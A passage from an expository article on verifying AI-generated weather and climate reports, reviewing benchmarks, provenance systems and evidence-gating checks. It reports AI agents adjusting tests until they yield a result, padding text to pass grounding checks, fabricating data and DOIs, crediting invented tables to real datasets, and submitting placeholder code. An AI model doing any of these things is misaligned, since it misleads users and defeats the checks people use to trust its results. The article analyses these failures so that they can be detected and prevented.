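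2. Resolve the place and time. A checker can easily pick the wrong area for "the southern Plains", or the wrong day, since 8 p.m. on a summer Saturday in Boston is already Sunday in the universal time that weather archives use. Varambally and colleagues gave their agent a tool that converts place names into map areas. When they took it away, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on easy questions fell from 86% to 43%.

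3. Write the operational test. The danger is adjusting the test until it gives a result. Varambally and colleagues describe an agent running GPT-5.2 that had to forecast extreme weather for December 2003. It looked for very strong winds, found none, lowered its threshold, and again found none. It then switched to unusually low pressure for the location and reported a storm over the Bering Sea. The actual event was a storm across the continental United States, which the agent never examined because it had looked only at the deepest low on the globe.

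4. Fetch the data. A program can load the wrong records without any error message. *CMIP-Forge* (2026) describes a climate-analysis agent that downloads ERA5 data and puts a code derived from the requested months into each file name, so that a question about winter can't reuse a saved file for summer. An early version of Fadurudeen's dataset contained ten tsunami warnings, and all ten were test messages.

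5. Compute the result. Code can run perfectly and still use the wrong unit or variable. When GPT-5.2 wrote its program in one go, half of its numerical answers were within about 0.01 standard deviations of the truth, but the worst 1% were off by more than 470. Letting the model look at its results and revise the code cut that figure to 0.95. Anyone who glanced at the worst answers would probably have noticed the problem.

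6. Compare the claim with the result. If the tolerance is too tight, honest rounding fails, and if it is too loose, nearly anything passes. Varambally and colleagues accept a number within 0.05 standard deviations, which suits a calculated answer but not a phrase such as "around 1008 hPa". The checker also has to match a place to a grid. *Observation-driven correction of numerical weather prediction for marine winds* (2025) used the nearest ERA5 grid point and hour for each marine observation, and found that interpolating between the four nearest points was no more accurate. That may not hold in a mountain valley, where conditions change over a few kilometres.

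7. Give the verdict. Here the common mistake is to force missing evidence into "true" or "false". Raters for *NewsBench* mark a claim as false only when evidence clearly contradicts it and mark everything else as true, including ambiguous cases. This protects a news writer from unfair accusations, but it would pass an invented front over a part of the ocean with no data.

Each verdict also has to be defined before anyone sees the results. Fadurudeen first labelled 9.1% of the complete system's answers as false reassurance, then replaced the yes/no label with seven categories. The figure fell to zero because none of those answers had denied the danger. The new categories are reasonable, and Fadurudeen discloses the change, but a reader can't be sure it would have been made if the first result had been zero.

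### Testing a claim about the jet stream

Checking a single sentence can take a lot of work. For example, one claim that Varambally and colleagues took from a NOAA report is that a jet of more than 150 knots lay across the east central United States, with a favourable "left exit region" over New England.

A jet is a band of fast wind near the height where airliners fly, and its fastest stretch is called a jet streak. Air speeds up as it enters the streak and slows down as it leaves through the downstream end, called the exit region. In the northern hemisphere, air tends to spread apart in the left half of the exit region (looking downstream). Air from below rises to replace it, which helps storms develop.

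The benchmark supplies ERA5 data for one day at four times, six hours apart, on a grid of 1.5°, or about 167 km from north to south. The wind comes as an eastward part $u$ and a northward part $v$, and the wind speed is

$$V = \sqrt{u^2 + v^2}$$

One knot is 0.5144 m/s, so the threshold is 150 × 0.5144 = 77.2 m/s. The exit region depends on how the speed changes along the wind ($A$) and towards its left ($C$):

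$$A = \frac{u}{V}\frac{\partial V}{\partial x} + \frac{v}{V}\frac{\partial V}{\partial y} \qquad C = -\frac{v}{V}\frac{\partial V}{\partial x} + \frac{u}{V}\frac{\partial V}{\partial y}$$

If $A$ is negative, the air is moving into slower wind, as it does in an exit region. If $C$ is negative, the wind weakens to the left of the flow, so the point lies on the left side of the streak. Suppose the wind over Vermont blows from the west, and its speed drops towards both the east and the north. Both numbers are then negative, so Vermont passes the test for being in the left exit region.

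| Part of the claim | Calculation | What to define first |
|---|---|---|
| The wind exceeds 150 knots | Compare the largest $V$ with 77.2 m/s | Which heights and which of the four times count |
| The jet lies across the east central US | Outline the area where $V$ is above 60 m/s, say, and see how much of the region it crosses | The region's borders, the speed for the outline, and "across" |
| Its left exit region is over New England | Count the New England grid cells where $A$ and $C$ are both negative | How far downstream the exit region extends, and how many cells are enough |
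| The exit region is favourable | Check that the air is spreading apart there, so that $\partial u/\partial x + \partial v/\partial y$ is positive | Favourable for what, and how strongly |

Only "150 knots" and "New England" have fixed meanings. The east central United States has no official border, so a checker might use the area 35–42° N, 75–90° W. Someone else could reasonably draw it further west and reach a different verdict. One remedy is to test several plausible regions and report whether the verdict changes.

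The test for the exit region has to include only cells downstream of this particular jet streak, because $A$ and $C$ are both negative over roughly a quarter of any weather map just by chance. New England covers only eight or nine cells on this grid, so one cell can change the result in a close case.

The parts of the claim can also get different verdicts. If the strongest wind in the data is 74 m/s, or 144 knots, the jet may be where the report puts it but still miss the threshold. A coarse grid underestimates the peak wind in a narrow jet, so the checker shouldn't give much weight to a miss that small. The sentence is also a forecast, but the benchmark pairs it with data for the date of the report. If the forecaster meant the following day, the check would use the wrong day's data, however accurate the calculation.

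### How Zephyrus turns claims into code

Thousands of reports contain too many sentences to check by hand, so Varambally and colleagues automate part of the work. GPT-4.1 extracts claims about measurable changes, extremes and relationships between variables from NOAA reports. The pipeline turns each claim into a question with blanks for the place, time and variable. A language model then writes code that can answer any version of the question from ERA5 data. Finally, people review the questions for scientific interest and the code for errors.

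For example, a claim that Texas was ten degrees warmer than Ohio could become a general question about whether a variable's average in one region exceeds its average in another by a given amount. The same code could then compare humidity in Spain and France. The benchmark has 29 such templates with ten questions each. A person needs to check the code only once per template, which makes the method practical for large numbers of claims.

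The pipeline uses the original NOAA sentence to generate new questions for a model, though, and doesn't judge whether the sentence itself is correct. Checking a real report would also require a program that matches each sentence to the right template, and many sentences, including the one about the jet, would need a template that doesn't yet exist.

A separate task does test original claims. GPT-4.1-mini extracted them from NOAA reports dated 1988 to 2024, and a model has to answer "true" or "false" when asked whether a day of ERA5 data supports the claim. The appendices give these F1 scores, in percent:

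| Model | No data | Writes code once | Can revise its code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 48.2 | 33.1 | 32.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.1 | 33.6 | 37.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.0 | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.0 | 26.5 | 29.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.0 | 26.2 | 26.2 |

A model with no weather data got the highest F1 score, but this is an artefact of the measure. F1 here depends on how well a model identifies the true claims, so answering "true" often tends to raise it. The task has 200 claims, and the published recall figures fit a set with 100 true ones. GPT-5-Mini without data answered "true" 95 times and was right 47 times, which is what guessing would give. A program that always answered "true" would score 66.7%, higher than any system in the table. If the other 100 claims were all false, the most accurate system got only about 56% of its answers right.

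The same models did much better once somebody had defined the test. GPT-5.2 had an F1 of 90% on the template that compares regional averages, though on only about ten questions. These models are no longer the strongest, and current models may be better at choosing their own definitions.

Some of the failure probably comes from the task itself. Varambally and colleagues describe people checking that the claims were clear and verifiable and that the false versions were properly negated, but they don't mention anyone calculating the answers from ERA5. A claim appears to count as true because a NOAA forecaster wrote it, so a mistaken forecast would put a wrong answer in the key.

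Another problem with their printed example of a false claim is that the data supplied with it, like the data for the written reports, include no precipitation. The claim predicts dry conditions in western Washington and British Columbia, where the forecaster had predicted heavy precipitation. A careful agent might conclude that the data support neither version and, with only two answers available, would have to answer "false" to both. The benchmark would mark it right on the dry version and wrong on the wet one. This may help explain why GPT-5.2 accepted only 17 of the 100 true claims.

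The false claims also differ from the errors that models make on their own. A language model produced them by negating true claims, so "heavy precipitation" became "minimal precipitation" for the same place and time. Each false claim is therefore the opposite of something the forecaster considered important that day. A model writing its own report may instead put a real trough 400 km too far east or add a weak front on a quiet day. These errors are much closer to the truth, and they may involve features that the original report doesn't mention, so negating its claims wouldn't produce them. A checker that catches every negated claim could still miss most of these errors.

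### AFDBench and the limits of matching numbers

In AFDBench, Singh and colleagues use short programs to check a discussion directly. They collected 7,732 discussions from 13 offices in seven climate regions between January and April 2026. They trained on discussions from 11 of the offices and kept the 1,033 from Boston and Morristown, Tennessee, for testing.

They use three scores. Met-Align compares the two- and three-digit numbers in the generated text, $N_{\text{model}}$, with those in the human text, $N_{\text{human}}$:

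$$\text{Met-Align} = \frac{|N_{\text{model}} \cap N_{\text{human}}|}{|N_{\text{human}}|} \times 100$$

Style-Align measures how many of the professional terms in the human text, from a list of 11, also appear in the model's text, as a share. Input-Grounding averages three checks against the input file. The first gives full marks if the model's text contains any number within 3 °F of the input temperature, and half marks if it contains one within 10 °F. The other two check for the correct wind direction and a correct description of the pressure as high or low.

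| System | Met-Align (%) | Style-Align | Input-Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained with rewards | 13.73 | 0.619 | 0.940 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on human discussions | 14.05 | 0.318 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained* | 13.77 | 0.331 | not given |
| Mistral-7B, untrained* | 12.95 | 0.327 | not given |
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, untrained* | 12.84 | 0.338 | not given |

*Singh and colleagues tested these on 200 discussions only.

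These are all small models, well behind the current best. Fine-tuning on human discussions made no measurable difference, but training with rewards for temperature, for wind and pressure, and for professional format and vocabulary did help. The first two rewards closely resemble the Input-Grounding checks, so the rise from 0.881 to 0.940 mainly shows that the model learned to pass those checks.

Met-Align measures only recall. It doesn't penalize extra numbers, so a text that listed every number from 10 to 999 would score 100%. It also doesn't check what each number describes. One human-written discussion for Des Moines gives winds of 15 to 25 mph, gusts of 30 to 40 mph, and highs of about 40, 50 and 60 °F. A generated report that gave highs of 15 to 25 °F and gusts of 50 to 60 mph would match four of the six distinct numbers despite describing very different weather.

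The temperature check has a similar weakness. The Louisville file has a temperature of 68.2 °F, so a report with "a 70 percent chance of rain" would pass even if it forecast a high of 20 °F, because 70 is close enough to 68.2. A text that lists many temperatures will nearly always pass, since 14 numbers spaced six degrees apart are enough to match any temperature from 10 to 94 °F.

The temperature reward was at its maximum from the first step of training, and Singh and colleagues themselves consider whether the model might be including a range of plausible temperatures so that one is sure to match. They argue that the score of 0.940 on unfamiliar offices suggests the model is interpreting its input. But Input-Grounding uses the same any-number rule, so it can't rule out that the model is including a range. A stricter program would find the sentence that gives the temperature for the right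 hour and check only that number.

Even a strict version would test whether the text is faithful to the input file, not whether it is factually accurate, because the file is itself a forecast. Singh and colleagues mention checking against observations only as a future improvement. This should be fairly easy for temperature, since a program could fetch the station reading for the same hour.

### Tornado forecasts against tornado reports

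*AgentCaster* (Chen, 2025) compares models' forecasts with what happened. On each of 40 days from 1 March to 9 April 2025, models in 12 configurations did the job of a forecaster at the Storm Prediction Center. They could choose from 3,625 forecast maps and request up to 50 soundings, which are vertical profiles of the air above one place. Each then drew areas on a map showing the chance of a tornado within 25 miles, from 2% to 60%. Because the answer is a set of shapes with coordinates, the checker doesn't have to split sentences into claims or interpret vague regions.

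Tornado reports are points, so Chen spreads each one over the surrounding area with a bell-shaped curve about 120 km wide (its standard deviation). The program adds up the curves within 40 km of each location to get an expected number of tornadoes, $\lambda$, and converts it into a probability:

$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda}$$

A day on which $P$ stays below 2% everywhere counts as quiet, and 22 of the 40 days did.

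Chen then defines two hallucination scores, for which lower is better. TornadoHallucinationSimple is the share of days on which a model predicted some risk although the day was quiet. TornadoHallucinationHard also counts days when tornadoes did occur but the predicted area missed the real one completely. For each such day, the penalty is the highest risk the model predicted, so a false 30% counts 15 times as much as a false 2%. The score is the average penalty per day. A third score, TornadoBench, measures how well the predicted and actual risk areas overlap, with more weight on dangerous days.

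| Forecaster | Days with a valid forecast | Simple | Hard | TornadoBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm Prediction Center | 40 | 0.275 | 0.70 | 18.31 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39 | 0.385 | 2.56 | 8.51 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 36 | 0.444 | 1.92 | 7.23 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | 0.400 | 3.30 | 6.79 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 30 | 0.500 | 2.30 | 3.54 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 0.538 | 8.85 | 3.85 |
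| o3 | 40 | 0.550 | 5.50 | 3.27 |

The human forecasters were clearly better than every model tested, though newer models have since replaced all of those models. Chen also notes that GPT-5's TornadoBench score fell as its reasoning effort increased. That comparison is unreliable because the high-reasoning version produced a valid forecast on only 30 days.

"Hallucination" is a misleading name for the simple score, which mostly counts ordinary false alarms. The Storm Prediction Center's 0.275 means 11 days out of 40, so its experts predicted some risk on half of the 22 quiet days, but they hadn't made anything up. A forecast of a 2% chance usually ends without a tornado, and that doesn't make it wrong. The o3 model predicted risk on all 22 quiet days, which suggests that it couldn't recognise a quiet day, but the score can't show whether it invented evidence or misjudged real evidence. The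 hard score separates the experts from the models better because it gives little weight to a cautious 2% forecast.

The reference data also seem inconsistent with Chen's formula. By that formula, a single tornado report would raise the probability nearby to about 5%, so no day with a report should count as quiet, yet Chen lists five reports on the quiet days. The code may differ from the published formula, or the reports may have fallen outside the map. If neither is the case, the evaluation could have counted a correct tornado prediction as a hallucination.

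### Statements that physics rules out

A checker can reject some statements without fetching any data. If a report gives a temperature of 68 °F and a dew point of 72 °F for the same place and hour, at least one of the numbers is wrong. The dew point is the temperature to which air must cool before its moisture starts to condense, so it can't be meaningfully higher than the air temperature.

In *What is a realistic forecast?*, Ben-Bouallègue (2026) calls this kind of check falsification. The paper deals with forecasts from AI weather models, not written reports, and distinguishes three ways a forecast can be realistic: it can be close to what happened on a particular day, have the right statistics over many days, or obey the laws of physics. A forecast can be realistic in one way but not another. AI weather models captured Storm Ciarán's track well but generally underestimated its strongest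 winds, and they sometimes represented the physical processes behind its growth poorly.

Physics can also link two claims in the same report. Away from the ground, wind speed roughly follows the slope of a pressure surface, which is the height at which the air has a given pressure:

$$V \approx \frac{g}{f}\,\frac{\Delta Z}{\Delta n}$$

Here $g$ is gravity (9.81 m/s²), $\Delta Z$ is the change in height over a distance $\Delta n$ across the wind, and $f$ measures the effect of Earth's rotation, about $9.4 \times 10^{-5}$ per second at 40° N. For the jet of 77.2 m/s, the pressure surface must slope by about 74 m per 100 km. If a report puts a 150-knot jet over Ohio and describes the pressure surface there as almost flat, one of those statements must be wrong.

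This relation is only approximate, especially in sharply curved flow and near the ends of a jet streak, so a program should flag large conflicts and ignore small ones. The dew point rule is much firmer. Ben-Bouallègue writes that researchers still disagree about how to quantify physical realism, or whether they can. For now, experts often judge it by eye. For *Spectral-Aware Text-to-Time Series Generation with Billion-Scale Multimodal Meteorological Data* (2026), eight meteorology experts rated captions for 400 samples of weather data without knowing which system had written them. They found factual contradictions in 24.5% of GPT-4o's captions, 18.2% of Claude 4.5's and 3.8% of those from the team's own system. The three systems' average ratings for physical consistency were 3.12, 3.35 and 4.82 out of 5, respectively.

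That agreement across three systems doesn't mean one rating can replace the other. Checking a statement against the laws of physics can show that it is false, but not that it is true. For example, a trough and a ridge over Columbia are both physically possible, and only data for that day can show which one was there.

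## Letting the model write only from computed results

If one day's data can show whether a trough or a ridge lay over Columbia, a system can check the data before the model writes the sentence. Several teams have built systems that do this and tie statements to recorded calculations. The record of which data and calculation a statement came from is called its provenance.

Checking finished prose is slow and misses many errors. Checking the single sentence about the jet stream took four calculations, each with disputable definitions. Some mistakes happen in the data handling, where a reader of the report can't see them. *From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) describes a climate advice system that sent latitude and longitude to a species database in the wrong order for more than two years. The database returned species from the wrong part of the planet, and the language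 model wrote justifications for them. When a deep-sea fish turned up in an answer about an inland garden, the model wrote that it "signals proximity to marine systems". Such answers repeatedly passed casual review, and somebody found the error only by inspecting the code.

Kuznetsov and colleagues also cite an experiment by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, who used a language model to detect methodological flaws planted in AI-run research. The model's accuracy was 55% when it had only the finished paper and 82% when it also had the code and logs.

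### Workflows assembled from expert tools

A program can run without any error and still give a wrong answer that looks right. Zhou, Qian and Leung, in *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?*, call this a silent failure. In one example, GPT-5 wrote a program to calculate the water balance of six river basins. The program drew a polished figure with values within 1–2% of the correct ones, but it had ignored that coastal grid cells are partly sea, which pulled the basin averages towards zero.

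In ESFlow, the language model plans the analysis but doesn't write the code for it. Experts wrote 24 tools, about 5,000 lines of Python, that load data, match river gauges to grid cells, calculate statistics and draw plots. A program compiles descriptions of the tools into a catalogue. The model reads the catalogue and the user's request, then returns a short list of steps that specifies which tools to run, their settings, and which output feeds which input. Ordinary software checks the list against the catalogue and runs it. If a step fails, the software skips everything that depends on it, so the gap stays visible. The software then saves the workflow with the time and the code version, so anyone with the tools can repeat the analysis without a language model.

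The team tested ESFlow in 2026 on seven river and land hydrology tasks of 3 to 23 steps each. Six models attempted each task four times with the tools and four times by writing their own Python. A run succeeded only if its final numbers exactly matched a hand-built reference. When a run crashed, the model saw the error message and had up to three chances to fix the problem. Each column below covers 168 runs.

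| Outcome | Tools, first try | Tools, after repairs | Own code, first try | Own code, after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the reference | 137 | 143 | 9 | 15 |
| Wrong but plausible | 8 | 8 | 27 | 66 |
| Obviously wrong | 0 | 3 | 21 | 37 |
| Crashed or incomplete | 23 | 14 | 111 | 50 |

With the tools, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 83 of 84 first attempts. When models wrote their own code, repairs stopped 61 scripts from crashing, but 39 of those then gave wrong but plausible results and only 6 gave correct ones. A model can use an error message to see why a program stopped, but a missing area weight produces no error message. A second model might not catch the mistake, since five of the six models made the same one on the simplest task, averaging daily river flow into monthly means before looking for extremes.

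The comparison does favour the tools. The reference workflows appear to use the same tools, so a model that picks the right ones gets exactly the same numbers, while a script has to reproduce every choice of method. A script that made a different but defensible choice would count as a silent failure. The models also had to write each script without seeing the data, whereas coding agents now routinely look at it first. Models have also improved since, so 5% is probably too low for a current agent. Still, Zhou and colleagues trace 24 of the 27 initial silent failures to units, averaging or the choice of algorithm, and many of those were surely real errors.

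ESFlow guarantees that a calculation follows the method the experts wrote, but not that its settings are right. In all four of its water-balance runs, the small model o4-mini treated "1985–1989" as only the two years 1985 and 1989, and got a wrong answer despite a complete record of the calculation. An old tool may also keep running but return wrong numbers if a new version of the climate model changes its output format. ESFlow produces numbers and plots, so a person or a model still has to put them into words.

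### Answers from official ocean data

Chen, Gajbhar and colleagues (2025), in *OceanAI*, describe a system that does write the answer. A Llama 4 Scout model turns a question such as "What was the water level in Boston in May 2020?" into a function call with a place and a date. The function fetches data from NOAA and calculates the statistics. It returns a short text summary, any plots, and the numbers with their source, units, location and period. The model then writes an answer from this output and the results of two searches, one of the web and one of 235 papers and 23 NOAA reports.

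The team compared OceanAI with ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok on 14 questions. Seven required facts from web pages or documents, and all four systems did well on these. The other seven required values from NOAA datasets, and only OceanAI answered any of them correctly. The test was very small, and OceanAI has functions for the datasets in all seven data questions. The chatbots in the printed example were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, which newer models have replaced.

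That example asked for Boston's highest water level in 2024. OceanAI answered 2.79 m above mean sea level, at 17:00 on 13 January, and named the tide gauge. Gemini answered 9.64 feet, or 2.94 m. Chen and colleagues call this a miscalculation, but Gemini's subtraction was right (14.41 − 4.77 = 9.64), so any error must be in the figures it subtracted. OceanAI's answer may be slightly low, because it may have used hourly readings and missed a peak between them. The time it gave is exactly on the hour, and it uses hourly readings for a similar question, although NOAA also publishes readings every six minutes. Because OceanAI named the gauge, anyone can look up the readings and check whether it missed the peak.

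A number can also be traceable but wrong for the question. When the team asked for the sea surface temperature in the Gulf of Mexico in 2019, OceanAI returned a map for one day, 31 December. This kind of mistake seems to be common. Kuznetsov and colleagues cite TerraBench, a set of 403 Earth-science tasks on which agents were much better at choosing the right tool than at getting an acceptable number. More than 84% of the agents' numerical results fell outside the tolerance, and a main cause was that they used the wrong region, period or other settings.

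The source label needs checking too. A sample package in the OceanAI paper labels June 2023 sea surface temperatures as coming from CORA, NOAA's coastal ocean reanalysis, but according to the paper's list of datasets, OceanAI's version of CORA contains only water levels and ends in 2022. The example is probably just careless, but a real label can also be wrong if the code fills it in incorrectly. Chen and colleagues also don't describe any program that compares the finished answer with the package, so the model could still miscopy a number or add one.

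*OceanMind* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to three-dimensional ocean data. One model plans the analysis using 63 written guides, and ordinary software runs the plan with 125 tools. Another model writes the answer from "evidence packets", short summaries of computed trends, extremes and event counts. If no tool fits, a third model writes new code, which brings back some of the risk that ESFlow avoids.

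The main test of OceanMind used 240 questions about the seas around China and scored whether each system ran suitable calculations for the right variables, region and dates. It didn't measure whether the written answers agree with the evidence packets. OceanMind passed 91.2% of the questions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while a general-purpose agent with the same model and tools passed 64.2%. The team derived the reference tool sequences from OceanMind's own guides, which probably helped it. Zhang and colleagues also compared OceanMind's maps with satellite temperatures and 19 measurements taken near the seabed, and found similar large-scale patterns. That supports the ocean model behind the maps but doesn't test the written answers.

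### Claims that must pass fixed checks

*VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) puts a program between the written claims and the reader. In its test case, an optimiser chooses credit cards based on someone's spending habits, and a language model explains the choice. But the method would suit any system that calculates its results before a model writes about them.

The program first collects the optimiser's results into numbered pieces of evidence and lists every name and number they contain. The model then writes its explanation as a series of claims. With each claim, it has to declare the evidence, names and numbers that the claim uses. Four checks, or gates, follow:

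1. The declared evidence must exist.
2. The declared names must be on the list of names.
3. The declared numbers must match the listed numbers character for character.
4. The evidence must be the right type for the claim. In a weather report, for example, a claim about a record high would have to cite a comparison with past years, not just that day's temperature.

The program sends failed claims back to the model once, with the reasons. It then releases only the claims that pass. Gupta tested 150 combinations of spending profile and goal between March and May 2026, with these results when the models had the full evidence:

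| Model | Claims that passed at first | After one repair | Passing claims per explanation at first | After one repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.7% | 28.0% | 1.60 | 1.74 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40.1% | 41.3% | 4.29 | 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% | 54.3% | 7.15 | 6.67 |

After the repair, all 841 of Sonnet's failed claims cited the wrong type of evidence, and only one also had a wrong number. These failures, nearly half of its claims, should therefore not be read as hallucinations. Some rejections were too strict, because the program treats 2400.0 and 2400.00 as different numbers. Three people judged 25 claims against the evidence for the first three gates, and their majority verdict agreed with the program only half the time. In a separate sample of 25 for the fourth gate, the majority verdict agreed with the program 88% of the time.

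VERITYGATE guarantees that the declared items pass these checks, but it never inspects anything the model leaves undeclared. If a weather claim reads "A low of 1008 hPa lies over Kansas, with gusts of 60 mph" and the model declares only the pressure, the gusts reach the reader unchecked. This happened in Gupta's human study, where the program passed a claim with empty declarations even though all three people rejected it. A program could easily extract every number from the text and require a declaration for each, but doing the same for words, such as an undeclared "cold front", would be harder. Gupta leaves combining both kinds of checking to future work.

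Another gap in the number check, as Gupta describes it, is that a number only has to appear somewhere in the evidence. If the data gave 1008 hPa for Kansas and 1024 hPa for Ohio, a claim that swapped the two values could pass all four gates. AFDBench's number matching has the same weakness.

### Keywords and a block of evidence

*Hierarchical AI-Meteorologist* (Sukhorukov, Zakharov and colleagues, 2025) has the model state its evidence in words. Ordinary software collects an hourly forecast and the normal climate for a city, then calculates six-hourly and daily summaries. It handles calculations that a language model might get wrong, such as averaging wind directions on a circle, so that 350° and 10° average to north rather than south. A language model uses these tables to write a summary, three to five keywords, and a "proof" block that lists the patterns behind them. The proof should include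 at least one supporting pattern for each keyword. A second model edits the style and is instructed not to change the facts.

The team tried this on five-to-six-day forecasts for four cities in October 2025, and its own members judged the reports. They don't name the language model, and they didn't score the reports or compare them with reports written without keywords. Their conclusion that the method makes reports easier to verify is plausible, but these four cases can't show that the method makes reports more accurate.

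In the Manila report, the model wrote that temperatures were slightly below the normal maximum of about 31.5 °C, "indicating a mild warm anomaly", and chose "warm_anomaly" as a keyword. Sukhorukov and colleagues attribute this to the choice of thresholds, but a temperature below normal is a cool anomaly under any threshold. For Da Nang, Vietnam, the keyword was "frontal_passage", although the proof described the wind shift from about 10° to 42° as consistent with either a front or tropical influence.

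The proof can be wrong, because the same model writes it along with the summary, and no program checks one against the other. The team lists pressure changes among the patterns that a proof can cite, but the forecast tables they describe contain no pressure data. The proof still helps a human reader, who can spot the Manila mistake in seconds because the temperature and the keyword appear together.

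### When the data are made up

Tying a sentence to a calculation helps only if the data in the calculation are real. Kuznetsov and colleagues list 28 failures from four systems that their own group developed between 2023 and 2026, including the climate-analysis agent *CMIP-Forge*. They warn readers not to infer how often such failures happen, because the list contains only those that left a record. Several of the cases involve fabrication. The table gives three of them, with the safeguard that the group adopted for each:

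| What the agent did | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| After a failed download, it filled variables named like climate model output with random numbers | A program reads the code before it runs and stops it if it finds this pattern |
| It invented climatologies (averages of past weather) and lookup tables, and credited them to real datasets | The group banned synthetic substitutes, so a tool that can't reach its source must report a failure and name what is missing |
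| It cited 21 DOIs, the permanent identifiers of publications, in a literature review, and 7 had never appeared in its search results | A program compares every DOI with the sources that the agent retrieved |

The check for random numbers has stopped real runs, but it relies on variable names. CMIP-Forge looks for names such as "mpi_sst" (sea surface temperature from one climate model), so the same random numbers might get through in a variable called "field". Banning random numbers completely wouldn't work, because many legitimate statistical tests use them. The DOI check shows that the agent found a publication, but not that the publication supports the sentence that cites it.

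Almost every other check can miss invented data. Suppose an agent can't download the pressure data for Kansas, so it fills a grid with random values between 1003 and 1020 hPa and reports the lowest value as a low of 1003 hPa. VERITYGATE would pass the number because it matches the grid and the calculation is on record. A physics check would find nothing odd about it. Comparing the sentence with the "observations" that the agent saved wouldn't expose the error either, because they are the same random values.

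Review by other models may not help either. CMIP-Forge gives its reviewers the minimum, mean and maximum of each result, and the invented pressures would look normal. It also instructs the agent to reject any criticism that contradicts these statistics. This is sensible when a reviewer is wrong, but if the data were invented, the agent would defend them. CMIP-Forge also reports that some revision requests were never resolved and that the agent sometimes submitted placeholder code for review.

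The checker therefore has to go back to the official archive. Kuznetsov and colleagues want every result to come with a provenance record that lists the identifier and version of each dataset, the code, the software environment and every tool call. They also want archives to publish a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, for each version. A checker could then confirm that the agent used the real file, and the random grid for Kansas would match none of the published checksums. For one complete CMIP-Forge run, the group recalculated the numbers from the original files. Rerunning the agent's code isn't enough, because the program that swapped latitude and longitude would swap them again.

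Missing data can lead to unsupported answers even when no file is faked. In one session, the table of climate data arrived empty, and the system wrote a fluent answer without warning the user. Kuznetsov and colleagues suggest that each download should come with a list of what the agent requested, what arrived and what didn't. In another case, a model wrote that an inland city was "approximately 392 kilometres from the nearest coastline", although its data contained no such distance. The figure was roughly right. The catalogue's remedy is to label every number with its source, which would have shown that this one had none.

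### What these systems leave out

One objection to these systems is that they limit a report to what somebody has already built a tool for. A forecaster's discussion explains which computer forecast looks most trustworthy, but ESFlow has no tool for making that judgement. Filtering also removes content. After one repair, Llama's explanations had fewer passing claims, with no clear gain in the share that passed. About a quarter of GPT-4o-mini's explanations had no passing claims left.

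Zhou and colleagues reply that researchers can keep adding tools. A language model can draft a new one, and because each tool does one narrow job, a few tests are usually enough to validate it. Kuznetsov and colleagues accept that their approach is restrictive by design and may exclude useful datasets with incomplete documentation. They would rather have an agent answer "unknown" than give a confident wrong estimate.

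These replies are convincing for temperatures, trends and climate indices, which have fixed definitions and recur across reports. They are less convincing for unusual weather, when readers most need an explanation and a suitable tool is least likely to exist. Even under the restriction, a model doesn't always answer "unknown" when it should. Zhou and colleagues note that some models still assemble a workflow from the available tools when the request lies outside the catalogue.

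The more serious objection is that nobody checks the interpretation. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that ESFlow removes software errors but leaves scientific judgement to the user. That is reasonable when the user is a hydrologist, but someone reading a public weather report can't be expected to make that judgement.

OceanMind goes further by letting its writing model link a cause to an effect only if the system has run the relevant calculations. For questions about environmental health, the model must also separate computed evidence from indirect support and gaps in the data. In a study of algal blooms in the East China Sea in spring 2015, fresh coastal water covered 34.5% of the bloom hotspots but only 13.0% of the region. Zhang and colleagues rightly describe this as an association that doesn't establish a cause.

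But a model can run the right calculation and still write a sentence that doesn't follow from it. In the Gulf of Mexico, OceanMind found no hypoxia (dangerously low oxygen) events under a strict threshold, but 415 "hypoxia-like" events between June and September 2025 under a looser threshold that the user requested. If the model had dropped "-like", the sentence would have been misleading despite its complete provenance record. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that models can overstate weak evidence and that their safeguards don't replace expert review.

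A program can do some of the interpretation by calculation. For example, it could subtract Manila's normal maximum temperature from the average forecast maximum and let the model write "warm anomaly" only if the result is positive. "Frontal passage" is harder to compute because somebody first has to decide what counts as a front, and a wind shift at one location isn't enough to identify one.

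## Finding features, indices and terms that do not exist

Checking whether a front exists is harder than checking a city's temperature. If a report gives Friday's high in Columbus, Ohio, as 75 °F and the airport recorded 68 °F, a checker can find the error with one lookup. The checker can't look up a cold front across Ohio the same way, because weather archives store temperature, wind and pressure, not fronts.

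An invented index can be even harder to catch, because a query for a meaningless name may still return a number. Suppose a model writes that the "Central Plains Moisture Index", a name made up for this example, is 0.62. An agent told to verify this could average relative humidity over Kansas and Nebraska, get 0.61, and mark the claim as supported.

Agents often select the wrong data when they write queries. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026) tested them on data from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. In the worst of four set-ups, 46 of the 71 programs that ran gave a wrong answer, and 39 of those had filtered for the wrong data. Even in the best set-up, 18 of 87 were wrong. An agent that checks its own work may still miss its errors. *Fail Loudly* (2026) examined 580 failed runs of one such agent, DS-STAR, and found that 405 had delivered normal-looking results.

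An empty result doesn't prove that something is invented. *SilentProbe* (2026) tested agents on online data services, and 94 of 192 runs ended with a query that returned no rows. In 41% of those 94 runs the user got a false negative, and in 12% a made-up figure. Agents tried another search term in only 11 of the 94, and none of them recovered the data. One tried "information security", "security" and "cybersecurity", but the service accepted only the term "it".

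### Turning a feature into a rule

A checker can test for a feature by applying a published rule that defines it. For example, a report may claim that a blocking high lies over Scandinavia. Atmospheric blocking happens when a high-pressure system stays almost still for several days and diverts the usual westerly winds, often bringing a heatwave in summer or a cold spell in winter. To identify blocking, NOAA's climate monitoring office uses a rule that Tibaldi and Molteni published in 1990, though the Climate Prediction Center's *Blocking Index Definition* warns that every definition of blocking involves some subjectivity.

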